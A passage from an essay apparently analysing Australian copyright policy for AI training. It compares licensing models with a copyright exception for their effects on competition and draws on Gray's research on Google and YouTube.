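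The harm to competition depends on how the licence works. A collecting society could charge a percentage of revenue and offer everyone the same terms. Australian law already lets a user go to the Copyright Tribunal if a society refuses a licence or asks an unreasonable price. Private deals are worse for competition, particularly if they are exclusive. Many are also confidential, so outsiders can't compare what large and small developers pay, and the evidence that licensing entrenches the leaders is still mostly economic reasoning.

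An exception would remove the fee for everyone, but it would not put small and large companies on equal terms. The big developers would still have more chips, staff and customers, and Google would still own YouTube. The big developers might gain the most from an exception, because they can process the most material. The cost of licences is a good argument for standard terms or cheaper access for small firms and researchers, but a much weaker one for letting the largest companies train for free.

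Gray has taken no position on this either, and her research on Google could support opposite policies. A reader worried about the collection that Google kept after the Google Books case might want AI companies to seek permission and pay, or at least to face conditions on what they do with their copies. But *Google Rules* also describes film studios, record labels and publishers pushing for ever stronger copyright at the public's expense, and Gray and Kaye found that YouTube creators avoided lawful uses for fear of claims. These concerns might lead a reader to prefer a copyright exception, especially for research and small developers.

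Gray's research more consistently opposes settlements that large companies negotiate among themselves and then apply to everyone else. By inference, the quota model fits that description best. A few rights holders would sign confidential deals with a few AI companies, permitting the use of works created by thousands of people who had no part in the deals. The guidelines she proposed for platforms in 2017 would translate fairly directly into conditions for any licensing scheme, such as published terms and a right of reply, but they would not decide whether training should need permission.
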